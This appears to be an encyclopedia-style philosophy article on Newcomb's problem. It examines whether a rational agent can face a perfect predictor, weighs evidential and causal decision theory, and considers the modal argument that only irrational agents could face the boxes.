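# Can a rational agent face a predictor who already knows its choice?

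## Newcomb's problem, the predictor and the rational agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take one box or two. Before she chooses, a being that is very good at predicting such choices predicts hers and fills one of the boxes accordingly. Most of the philosophical writing on the problem is about which choice is rational, but some of it addresses the prior question of whether a rational agent could face those boxes and have a choice to make.

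### The two boxes

Nozick retold the story in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in March 1974, when Martin Gardner turned over his *Scientific American* column to him to answer readers' letters. The agent has enormous confidence in a Being that has correctly predicted many of her choices, and those of many other people in the situation she is about to face. Nozick suggested picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of the agent's brain to check a theory of terrestrial psychology, or as God. Later writers mostly call the Being the predictor.

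The agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before she chooses, the predictor forecasts what she will do. If it expects her to take only the second box, it puts the million there. It leaves that box empty if it expects her to take both or to decide by a coin toss or some other random event, so she can't evade the forecast by randomizing. Philosophers call taking only the second box one-boxing, and taking both two-boxing. She knows all of these rules, and the predictor knows that she knows them.

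In Nozick's version she could see into neither box. Many writers since have made the $1,000 box transparent, which, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), eases the exposition and leaves the structure alone. There are four ways for things to turn out:

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (the million is there) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (the opaque box is empty) |
|---|---|---|
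| **She takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

That table assumes several conditions that people seldom state in full. Neal (2026) lists them in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, which tries to settle a debate that has gone fifty-seven years without a consensus. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent begins to deliberate, and nobody can alter the contents afterwards. The agent has ample time to think and is free to reconsider any view she arrived with. "Free" has its ordinary sense here and need not imply that her decision escapes causal laws. She cares only about the money, plays once, and knows how accurate the predictor is. Causation does not run backwards in time, so her choice does not bring about the forecast.

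Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. Suppose that 99 in every 100 people take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every one-boxer, and nobody ever finds a million dollars. The puzzle needs a predictor that is accurate about both groups, so the relevant accuracy is the chance of a correct forecast given the agent's choice.

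Another of Neal's conditions bears on whether rational agents can face the problem. The people who enter his imagined facility may come from a restricted group, such as readers of decision theory, but the group must include people who would make each choice, since the problem would otherwise be uninteresting. If exactly one choice is rational, then some of the people who enter choose irrationally, but this doesn't imply that any particular person does.

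In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow found that the contributors use the name "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently. José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if the two leading decision theories disagree about it. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the agent should regard her choice as a cause of the earlier prediction, in which case the two theories agree. The discussion below uses Nozick's own version, in which the choice has no influence on the prediction.

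### Two ways of working it out

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the act whose performance would be the best news. The value of an act A is the sum, over the states S that the world might be in, of Pr(S | A) × V(S & A), where Pr(S | A) is the probability of S given that she performs A, and V(S & A) is how good the outcome of performing A in S would be for her.

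Let V be the number of dollars she takes home, and let p be the predictor's accuracy. Then:

- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 1,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. Gallow uses a predictor that is only 60% reliable; with the amounts in the table above, one-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. At 90%, the figure in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, the values are $900,000 and $101,000. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner made this calculation and saw no further difficulty. Nozick replied that the cutoff of 0.5005 assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. The cutoff would be different for someone to whom $1,000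 means a great deal when she has nothing but very little when she already has a million.

The formula assumes that the agent gives each choice some probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition of Pr(S | A) as Pr(S & A) divided by Pr(A), which has no value when Pr(A) is zero. An agent who is already certain that she will not one-box therefore cannot use the formula to calculate what one-boxing is worth. The formula also assumes that she still regards her act as evidence about the forecast. Bermúdez, as Gallow reports him, thinks this fails in realistic cases because she could learn so much about the likely forecast before choosing that her choice would give her no further evidence. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. Neal excludes this by stipulating that nothing the agent knows, including her own leanings, may change how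 accurate she takes the predictor to be, given what she does.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent picks the act she expects to cause the best results. Her choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, so she should use the same probability for the million whichever act she is assessing. Call that probability q:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000q
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

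Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of q. Her estimate of q may well change while she deliberates, since a growing inclination to take both boxes is a reason to suspect that the predictor foresaw it, but the difference stays the same. The payoff table shows this without any probabilities, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. As Nozick stressed in Gardner's column, people who find this argument convincing expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

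However, whether one act dominates depends on how the possibilities are divided. Nozick drew a second payoff table, with one column for "he predicts correctly" and one for "he predicts incorrectly". One-boxing yields $1,000,000 if the prediction is correct and nothing if it is incorrect, while two-boxing yields $1,000 and $1,001,000 respectively, so neither act dominates. Anyone who relies on dominance therefore has to explain why the columns should be the contents of the box. Causal theorists answer that the agent's act has no influence on the contents but partly determines whether the prediction is correct.

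Nozick used an example to show that an act can be evidence of something without influencing it. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene responsible also produces a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer the scholarly life. He reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that he carries the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's choice of career does not affect who his father was. In the same column, he also warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with Newcomb's problem, since whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

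In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed a formal repair that replaces Pr(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain." Since the agent's act does not cause the forecast, "if I were to take both boxes, the million would be there" is exactly as probable as the million's being there. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the idea in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they kept both quantities, using one to measure how auspicious an act is and the other to measure how effective it is at getting what the agent wants.

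Who can face the predictor does not depend on which of these theories is correct. If the predictor is accurate enough for the theories to conflict, then on each theory one of the two acts is rationally required and the other is irrational, though the theories disagree about which.

### Predictors that err and predictors that do not

The bottom left and top right cells of the payoff table, $1,001,000 and $0, both record mistaken forecasts. If the predictor is never wrong, they drop out:

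| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | does not occur |
| **She takes both boxes** | does not occur | $1,000 |

If p equals 1, the evidential comparison is between $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The causal calculation keeps its form because it still includes the two outcomes in which the predictor errs, as what the agent would have received had she chosen differently with the boxes as they were. Philosophers disagree about whether a predictor that cannot err changes the rational choice.

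"Never wrong" is ambiguous, though. Fischer (2001), in *Critical Notice*, a review of Jordan Howard Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*, separates a merely inerrant predictor, which is never actually wrong, from an infallible one, which is necessarily correct. Together with the ordinary sort of predictor, this gives:

- **Fallible:** the predictor sometimes gets it wrong, or would over a long enough run. Some people walk away with $1,001,000 and some with nothing.
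- **Inerrant:** the predictor is in fact never wrong, though it could be. Nobody ever walks away with $1,001,000, but somebody could have.
- **Infallible:** the predictor could not be wrong, whatever the agent did. Nobody could walk away with $1,001,000.

An inerrant predictor never errs but could, so in the dictionary sense it is fallible too. This section uses "fallible" only for predictors that do err. An observer cannot tell from a perfect track record which kind of predictor she faces. Infallible and inerrant predictors would both make a thousand correct forecasts out of a thousand, and a fallible one that has been lucky so far might well have done the same. Nozick said only that the Being will "almost certainly" have foreseen the choice, which describes the agent's confidence and leaves open whether the Being ever errs.

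How sure the agent is, and whether error is possible, are separate matters. She can be certain that this forecast is right while granting that it might have been wrong, much as she can be certain that she locked the door this morning. The literature does not always keep them apart. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, an article in the journal *Erkenntnis*, "infallible" means "certainly actually correct", which fits an inerrant predictor that the agent fully trusts. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, are warier. They avoid writing that the predictor "has predicted" a choice, because on one reading of those words the choice must then occur, and write that it "has made a prediction" instead. (Their own complaint, that the problem is ill-formed, applies to every kind of predictor.)

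### What "rational agent" can mean

Newcomb's problem is traditionally about what it is rational for an agent to do given her beliefs. Maitzen and Wilson illustrate this with a transparent box that will explode when the agent touches it. If she has no reason to suspect this, it is rational for her to take the box, even though the outcome will be bad. So an agent can be rational even if her choices sometimes turn out badly, but the phrase "rational agent" could still mean several things.

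Calling the agent rational might mean only that she makes this choice rationally, which implies nothing about her other choices. She could take the right number of boxes for the right reasons and then buy a warranty she knows is worthless.

Calling an agent rational might mean that she always does what rationality requires, given her beliefs and aims. Philosophers often call such an agent ideally rational. She could choose badly in front of the boxes, as anyone could, but she never does.

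Calling an agent perfectly rational might also mean that her nature makes it impossible for her to choose irrationally. Such an agent differs from one who merely never lapses, just as an infallible predictor, which cannot err, differs from an inerrant one, which never does. The two kinds of agent are as easy to confuse as the two kinds of predictor. "She is perfectly rational, so she won't take the wrong option" sounds like the same remark as "she is perfectly rational, so she can't."

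The difference between a rational choice and a rational agent matters in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can concede to their opponents that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box well in advance, so that the predictor detects it and puts the million in the box. On this view, someone who arrives without that disposition and takes both boxes acts rationally in the circumstances, although her choice "is not the act of a maximally rational agent". The well-prepared person, on the same view, acts irrationally when she takes one box, and does so because she prepared rationally. If that is right, it is not obvious that anyone could be rational on every occasion and also meet this problem well prepared.

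Arguments about whether a rational agent can face the predictor depend on whether "rational agent" means one who cannot choose irrationally or one who merely never does. If she cannot choose irrationally, one of the two options seems unavailable to her from the start, but it takes a further argument to show this for an agent who merely never does.

Since the public debate began, some people have suspected that the problem leaves no room for a choice. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and five recommended some form of cheating. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and another four maintained that the predictor could not exist. In Gardner's column, Nozick summarized the charge of inconsistency as the claim that decisions that are almost certainly predictable are not free, and so are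 not choices. He thought this charge was hard to defend, because the predictor appears to be predicting choices. The doubt about rational agents starts instead from the agent's own reliability, so it would arise even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time.

If an agent is sure to choose rationally, is more than one option open to her when she faces the predictor? If not, is there an answer to what it is rational for her to do?

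## The argument that only an irrational agent could face the problem

Take an agent who is sure to do whatever is rational, and put her in front of a predictor that is never wrong. The following argument concludes that she can't be facing Newcomb's problem:

1. The predictor is never wrong.
2. Exactly one of the two acts is rational.
3. A rational agent performs the rational act.
4. So, for a rational agent, the prediction and the contents of the opaque box are already settled.
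5. A choice needs at least two open options.
6. Newcomb's problem offers a choice to whoever faces it.

Therefore, whoever faces Newcomb's problem is not rational.

The list omits the step that the other act is no longer open, meaning that the agent can no longer treat it as available while she deliberates. Without this step, the conclusion doesn't follow from the contents being settled. The step is supposed to hold because the other act would make the predictor wrong, and the predictor is never wrong.

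### The argument on either theory

Suppose CDT is correct. A rational agent then takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000. If she took only the opaque box, she would get nothing, and the predictor would have been wrong. The predictor is never wrong, so she can't take only the opaque box. She therefore has only one option and no choice to make. An agent who could take either option was not certain to take both boxes, so according to CDT that agent is not rational.

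If EDT is correct, a rational agent takes only the opaque box, and the predictor has put the million there. Taking both would get her $1,001,000 and make the predictor wrong, so she can't do that. This version is perhaps harder to believe, because if the $1,000 box is transparent, she can see money that nobody is stopping her from taking, and the argument implies that taking it is not an option for her.

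The rational agent ends up a thousand times richer if EDT is correct than if CDT is, but the conclusion is the same either way, so someone with no opinion about the two theories could accept the argument.

### What the premises rest on

Nozick didn't stipulate that the predictor is never wrong, though some versions of the problem do. The blog post *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) calls perfect accuracy the "limit case" and reports general agreement that the predictor's exact accuracy doesn't affect which strategy is rational. Arif Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think perfect accuracy makes a difference, and that people who think so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion.

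Those claims concern which act is rational. Perfect accuracy does matter a little to who can face the predictor. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a rational two-boxer is still sure to take both boxes, but the contents of the box are not settled, and one time in ten she finds the million. Without premise 1, a defender would have to argue from the agent's own reliability alone.

Premise 1 also seems too weak for the argument. It describes only an inerrant predictor, but the conclusion that an act is impossible because it would falsify the forecast requires an infallible predictor.

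Most people who argue about Newcomb's problem accept premise 2, that exactly one act is rational. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, build it into their definitions of the two positions. They favour two-boxing but reject the usual dominance argument for it, so even two-boxers disagree about what makes two-boxing rational. In one of their examples, an agent can take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all $100 in B if it predicted she would take A, all $100 in A if it predicted she would take B, and $50 in each if it predicted she would take the envelope. Whatever she believes about the boxes, she must expect at least $50 from one of them, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take the envelope, because whichever box she takes will probably be empty.

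One-boxers are fewer, but *The philosopher's paradox* lists Michael Dummett, Terence Horgan, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn among them. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing by considering an agent who already believes she will take both boxes, as a rational agent who knew herself well would if CDT were correct. The only aim that could justify her act is "getting more than I would if I were to one-box". According to the article, an aim of that form justifies an act only if, together with her beliefs, it gives rise to an aim she can describe without the "would", and her aim does not.

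Premise 2 is consistent with some compromises between the two camps. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) models the problem as a game in which the agent is unsure who moves first. The agent should take one box if her confidence in the predictor exceeds a threshold and both if it doesn't. An agent with given beliefs on either side of the threshold therefore still has one rational act. Premise 1 excludes the one accuracy at which EDT ranks the two acts equally. The philosophers who deny premise 2 think the problem is a true dilemma or has no answer.

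Premise 3 is true by definition if the agent is ideally rational, but it is less secure if rationality is a matter of how she chooses. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), a rational agent's choices need not always determine her actions, and she need not believe that they do. She might decide to take both boxes but fumble one. Her rationality would then determine her decision but not her act, and the predictor forecasts her act.

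It also matters whether the agent merely is rational or would have been rational whatever happened. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, uses a similar distinction for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If rational players know which round is the last, they will defect in it. Expecting that, they will defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Critics replied that players who had been cooperating might not expect each other to defect. Sobel attributes this reply to reading the assumption of rationality indicatively, as a claim about what the players actually are like. He restores the argument by reading the assumption subjunctively, as a claim that they would be rational whatever happened. As it stands, Premise 3 is indicative, because it is about what a rational agent does.

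Premise 4 follows from the first three if "settled" means only that there is already a fact about what the predictor foresaw and what is in the box. But there is such a fact for everyone who faces the predictor, and the agent may not know it. Fischer's *Critical Notice* quotes Sobel's description of someone who is sure that whatever he does has been predicted, but unsure which of several acts "that seem open to him" was predicted. Sobel thinks Newcomb's problem has a rational solution for such an agent, so he would resist any reading of premise 4 on which the rational agent can no longer see two options.

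Premise 5 rests on the ordinary idea that someone who can do only one thing is not choosing. Some philosophers would reject the premise because of Frankfurt cases, named after Harry Frankfurt. In these stories, a bystander will make the agent do something if she shows any sign of doing otherwise, but she does it for her own reasons and he never steps in. If she still counts as having chosen, then a choice doesn't need two open options. The main reply to the argument is to accept premise 5 but deny the omitted step, on the ground that a rational agent could choose irrationally even though she won't.

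Several writers deny premise 6, that the problem offers a choice. thiagovscoelho quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's verdict that the situation "simply cannot occur". *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent facing a perfect predictor's boxes is carrying out a decision made earlier, and that the usual framing wrongly presents this as making a decision. Maitzen and Wilson think the problem is ill-formed. They say that an agent who doesn't believe the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction should obviously take both boxes, but for that very reason isn't facing Newcomb's problem. These writers all object to the problem itself, whereas the six-premise argument concludes that only an irrational agent could face it.

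### Does the argument single out rational agents?

A predictor that is never wrong has also foreseen the act of an agent who will choose irrationally, and has filled the box to match. If she chose the other act, the predictor would be wrong. If that is enough to close an option, it closes one of hers, and by premises 5 and 6 she can't face the problem either. The argument would then show that nobody, rational or irrational, can face a predictor that is never wrong. Some of Gardner's readers believed something similar.

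A defender could answer that a rational agent's other option is unavailable because she is rational, not because of the forecast. We can work out what she will do just from knowing that she is rational, whereas an irrational agent might or might not choose irrationally this time. But then the predictor is irrelevant. A rational person who wants money is just as sure to take a $10 bill over a $5 bill when there is no predictor, and hardly anyone would conclude that only irrational people can have that choice. So a defender has to explain why a forecast and a reliable character together rule out an option that neither rules out alone, or else accept that rational agents have no choice whenever their rationality settles what they will do.

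### Who has argued this in print

The six premises are a reconstruction. The natural place to look for a published version is Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (*Noûs*, 1985). Ahmed's article on infallibility and Sobel's on backward induction later cited it. The title and these citations connect the article with perfect prediction, but they don't establish that Hubin and Ross held the premises or the conclusion, so neither should be attributed to them.

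Lewis makes a closely related argument in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He held that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. If she were sure, she would no longer have a decision problem, and EDT's standard, at least, would not distinguish rational acts from irrational ones for her. So she must lack some self-knowledge. She might be unsure what she believes or wants, but Lewis thought it most plausible that she is unsure which standard of rationality she will live up to. He concluded that nobody can still be deliberating and already be certain that she will do what is rational by EDT's standard.

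This conclusion is weaker than the six-premise argument's, since Lewis's deliberator only has to be unsure that she will be rational. She may in fact be perfectly rational and choose correctly.

Maitzen and Wilson also argue that if the agent believes the predictor foresaw two-boxing, it would be plainly irrational for her to take one box, because she believes that box is empty. An agent who accepts CDT and knows that she is rational has this belief about the predictor before she begins to deliberate. This point concerns what it would be rational for her to do, and doesn't yet establish what she is able to do.

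### Why ain'cha rich?

The claim that the predictor forces people to be irrational is easy to confuse with the better-known claim that it rewards irrational people.

One-boxers usually leave much richer than two-boxers, and have long taunted them with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, concluded instead that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will do well. Lewis quoted this with approval. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose there were no millions to be had, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

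James Joyce, another defender of CDT, describes a version in which a psychologist has paid a million dollars into the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse a $1,000 bill. Rachel takes the bill and Irene refuses it. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were the type to refuse, since that would have made her rich. According to Joyce, she is wishing for Irene's options without endorsing Irene's choice.

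Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this defence in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He grants that a powerful being could reward irrational thinking itself, for instance by paying only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision, so he denies that it rewards irrationality. He is right about how the payment works, but Lewis could accept that. If CDT is correct, taking one box is irrational, whatever reasoning leads to it.

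Who wins more also depends on what one holds fixed. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Erica wins far more on average over many rounds, but Chloe objects that Erica was offered more money. A one-boxer given Chloe's boxes would average $1,000 less than Chloe. Chloe also recalls a game in which both boxes were transparent. Fred saw the million and still left the $1,000 behind. He ended up richer than either of them, though they agree that he chose badly. Erica answers that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

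Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that EDT and CDT both recommend taking both transparent boxes, so followers of either theory tend to end up poor. He traces the dispute to the two sides testing different things. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in a test that varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed. But if the test varies which decision theory people use, and lets the predictor respond, followers of theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more.

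Lewis himself regarded the exchange as a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that it doesn't resolve the debate. His reason was that one-boxers need not accept the moral about rewards for irrationality even when "irrational" has their own meaning. Imagine a predictor that announces it will leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the box. By that standard:

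- One-boxing is irrational if Pr(M | one-boxing) is less than Pr(M | two-boxing) + 0.001, where 0.001 is $1,000 as a fraction of $1,000,000. But then the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, so the first probability is near 1 and the second near 0, and one-boxing is not irrational.
- Two-boxing is irrational if Pr(M | one-boxing) is greater than Pr(M | two-boxing) + 0.001. But then the million goes to two-boxers, the probabilities are reversed, and two-boxing is not irrational.
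- Neither act is irrational if the two sides are equal. But then the predictor never leaves a million, both probabilities are near 0, and two-boxing is ahead by the $1,000.

Each case contradicts itself, so no such predictor is possible. By convincingly announcing a reward for an act, the predictor makes the act rational by EDT's standard. (The puzzle resembles the Liar, a sentence that declares itself false. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, treats something he calls the Irrational Man Paradox alongside the Liar.)

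Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, propose that the person who misses out on the money is absurd, not irrational. A two-boxer can point to the £1,000 that the one-boxer left behind and ask "why ain't you richer?", and a one-boxer can borrow Lewis's answer that being richer is reserved for the irrational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think neither remark gives the other side a reason it has to accept, because each side judges by its own conception of rationality. The remarks instead make a choice look foolish, much as a turn in a comedy does, and they call this an aesthetic cost.

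If the predictor never errs, the two embarrassments are less evenly matched than this suggests, because nobody ever leaves with £1,001,000. The two-boxer can still say that the one-boxer would have had more by taking both boxes, but she can't point to anyone who got that much. In any case, the proposal doesn't affect the six-premise argument, because we can run it with each conception of rationality in turn, even if there is no neutral way to decide between them.

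### Why a reward forces nobody

A scenario rewards irrationality if irrational people do better in it. It forces irrationality if its description can't be true unless the agent is irrational. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a scenario that rewards irrationality, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures those whose rationality exceeds some minimal baseline. Rational people have every reason to wish they were below that baseline. But the scenario doesn't force irrationality, because rational people can meet the demon and are the ones it tortures.

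Newcomb's predictor can keep to its rule even if everyone it meets is rational. The rule is that if it foresees that someone will take only the opaque box, it puts a million dollars in that box. Suppose that CDT is correct and that a hundred ideally rational people visit the predictor one after another. Each takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. The predictor is right every time and never breaks its rule. A conditional rule can hold when no one meets its condition, just as a prize for running a mile in three minutes can be on offer even if no one wins it.

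A reward may still give people a reason to become irrational before they meet the predictor. David Gauthier, as Greene quotes him, held that a disposition to choose is rational if no alternative would be expected to yield more utility. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) continued a long dispute with Gauthier over whether it can be rational to act in ways that one knows to be worse for oneself. On either view, someone who ignores the incentive can still face the boxes, though she will do badly.

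The six-premise argument doesn't depend on the rewards either. If EDT is correct, rational people get the million, but it still follows from the argument that no rational person could face the predictor. One could even remove the million, leaving $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other, and have the predictor write its forecast on a slip of paper. Taking both boxes would then be rational on either theory, but taking only the empty box would not. The forecast would be as settled for a rational agent as the contents of the opaque box were, and taking only the empty box would still make the predictor wrong.

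## The reply that irrationality need only be possible

The six-premise argument relies on the unstated step that a rational agent can't take the other option, because the predictor would then be wrong. The main reply is that if she had taken the other option, the predictor would have foreseen it. So a rational agent can face two options and a predictor that never errs. It must be possible for her to choose irrationally, but she need not do so.

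### The two-world model

Suppose that two-boxing is rational, and consider two possible worlds, or complete ways that things could have gone:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **The forecast** | both boxes | only the opaque box |
| **Her choice** | both boxes | only the opaque box |
| **Her winnings** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Her choice by CDT's standard** | rational | irrational |

Let world 1 be the actual world. The predictor is right in both worlds. In world 1, exactly one act is rational, the agent performs it, and the predictor filled the boxes beforehand. If world 2 is a real possibility for her, she also has two options. Every premise of the argument is then true of a rational agent, so the premises can't show that she is irrational. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational can instead treat world 2 as actual and world 1 as the one in which she chooses badly.

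A causal theorist has to consider more than these two worlds. If they were the only ones that mattered, the agent would be choosing between $1,000 and $1,000,000, and it would be foolish to take both boxes. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) trace the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers to what each side thinks would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. One-boxers assume that the predictor would have anticipated the different choice. Two-boxers assume that the forecast would have stayed the same, so if someone who took both boxes had taken only one, the forecast would have been wrong and she would have received nothing. Fourny and colleagues think that people can rationally make either assumption.

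A defender of CDT therefore needs a third world, in which the predictor foresaw two-boxing but the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. The predictor errs in that world, but an inerrant predictor, one that is in fact never wrong, only has to be right in the actual world. So the unstated step fails even if we hold the forecast fixed, because it follows only that the agent won't take the other option, not that she can't. An infallible predictor, one that cannot be wrong, would exclude the third world, and it is harder to say whether anyone has the power to act against its forecast.

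*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) provides a formal framework in which both assumptions can be stated. Its players are "translucent", meaning that a player may believe that if she changed her strategy, the others would change theirs. In one example, each of two firms can sue the other, gaining a small amount g and costing the other firm a large amount L. Each firm thinks there is a probability ε that its plan to sue will leak, in which case the other firm will sue too. Neither sues if εL is greater than g.

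In the general case, a function f picks out the state that would result if a player switched from her strategy σ to another strategy σ′. Her strategy is rational if, for every alternative σ′,

u(σ, μ) ≥ u(σ′, μ′)

where u is her expected payoff, μ is what she believes the others are doing, and μ′ is what she believes they would be doing in the state that f picks out.

We can treat the predictor as the other player and start from world 1. If f holds the forecast fixed, the comparison is between $1,000 and nothing, so two-boxing is rational. If f lets the forecast follow her choice, the comparison is between $1,000 and $1,000,000, so two-boxing is irrational. The choice of f therefore affects which act is rational, but she has an alternative either way. Halpern and Pass also define a condition under which each player believes that everyone else would still be rational if she switched. The condition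 doesn't require her to believe that she would still be rational herself, so she can regard her own alternative as irrational.

### The slip about necessity

The reply also explains why the argument is tempting. These two claims are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, a rational agent does R.
- This rational agent necessarily does R.

If R is the rational act and "rational" means ideally rational, the first claim is true by definition, but it doesn't imply the second. For example, someone who stays home all evening necessarily doesn't go to the cinema that evening, but she may well have been able to go. In symbols, with I for "she is ideally rational" and □ for "necessarily", the premises □(I → R) and I imply R but not □R.

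The same mistake can occur with the forecast. Necessarily, if the predictor correctly foresaw that she would take both boxes, she takes both boxes, but it doesn't follow that she had to take them.

This is an old mistake in arguments for fatalism. Fischer reports that Sobel examined several arguments that try to derive our lack of freedom from trivial truths, and found that all of them depend on an ambiguity, either in the scope of a word like "necessarily" or in the mood of a verb. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, discusses a similar objection by David Hunt. Hunt uses □₀P to mean that P is true in every world an agent has the power to bring about from a given moment, with the past up to then held fixed. P doesn't imply □₀P, and Hunt finds it mysterious why rationality should require anyone who believes P to believe □₀P. Baker's answer covers only omniscient agents, who he thinks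 would have to reason like fatalists if they were perfectly rational.

A defender of the six-premise argument could repair it by adding □I, the premise that the agent could not have failed to be ideally rational. Together with □(I → R), this implies □R. More modestly, the defender could say that by the time she faces the boxes, her rationality is a fact about the past that she can no longer change. But an ideally rational agent always does what rationality requires, including on this occasion. If she chose irrationally now, she would not be ideally rational and never would have been. Her character up to now is a fact about the past, but it doesn't rule out a first lapse.

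### What "possible" has to mean

The reply requires world 2, or the third world with the empty box, to be possible. This could mean at least three things.

"Possible" could mean only that the description contains no contradiction. Both worlds pass that test, but so do many acts that nobody would call options. Sobel, as Fischer quotes him, imagines a man facing two doors with a prize behind each, who is sure that exactly one door is sealed shut. His leaving by the sealed door involves no contradiction, but he can't do it. So logical possibility is not enough for a choice.

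Calling an irrational act possible could mean that it is within the agent's power. Sobel understands free will as a capacity to choose something incompatible with what one will in fact do, and to do it as a result of choosing it. A rational two-boxer seems to have this capacity. She can reach the opaque box, she knows how to pick it up, and nobody will stop her from leaving the $1,000 behind. When reliable people say "I couldn't do that" about a physically easy act, such as abandoning a child at the roadside, they usually mean that love or horror would stop them. Nothing like that stops a two-boxer from taking one box; she merely thinks it would be a mistake.

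If power is what matters, it also matters which alternative world we consider. Fischer holds that an agent can perform only acts that extend the actual past. In world 1 the predictor has already foreseen two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, so the agent can't reach world 2, where the million is in the box. She can reach only the third world, where she gets nothing. If Fischer is right, the two-world model uses the wrong alternative, and the reply works only because an inerrant predictor could have been wrong. Terence Horgan would choose world 2, because he thinks that in Newcomb's problem we should let the forecast vary with the choice when we ask what would have happened. Lewis holds the past fixed, and Fischer regards the disagreement between Lewis and Horgan as a standoff. If the predictor is merely inerrant, the reply works whichever of them is right.

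Finally, "possible" could mean that nothing the agent knows rules the act out. Possibility in this sense doesn't guarantee two options, since the man in Sobel's example doesn't know which door is sealed but can still leave by only one of them. Fischer thinks it is enough for what he calls *making* a choice without *having* one, because the man could consider his reasons for each door and conclude that one would be the better choice. Sobel disagrees. He thinks someone who is sure that only one act is open to him can wonder what he is going to do, but not what to do.

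To answer the six-premise argument, the reply must use "possible" to mean "within the agent's power", because the argument tries to show that a rational agent can't do the other act. However, an open option is an act that she can treat as available while she deliberates, and having the power to do it may not be enough for that. Isaac Levi, whom Baker quotes, thinks that if someone is certain he won't hand over his wallet, handing it over is not a possibility as far as he is concerned. An agent who is certain that she will choose rationally might likewise have the power to take one box but be unable to treat that option as open. This difficulty comes from her belief about herself and would arise even without a predictor.

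### The agent who could not be irrational

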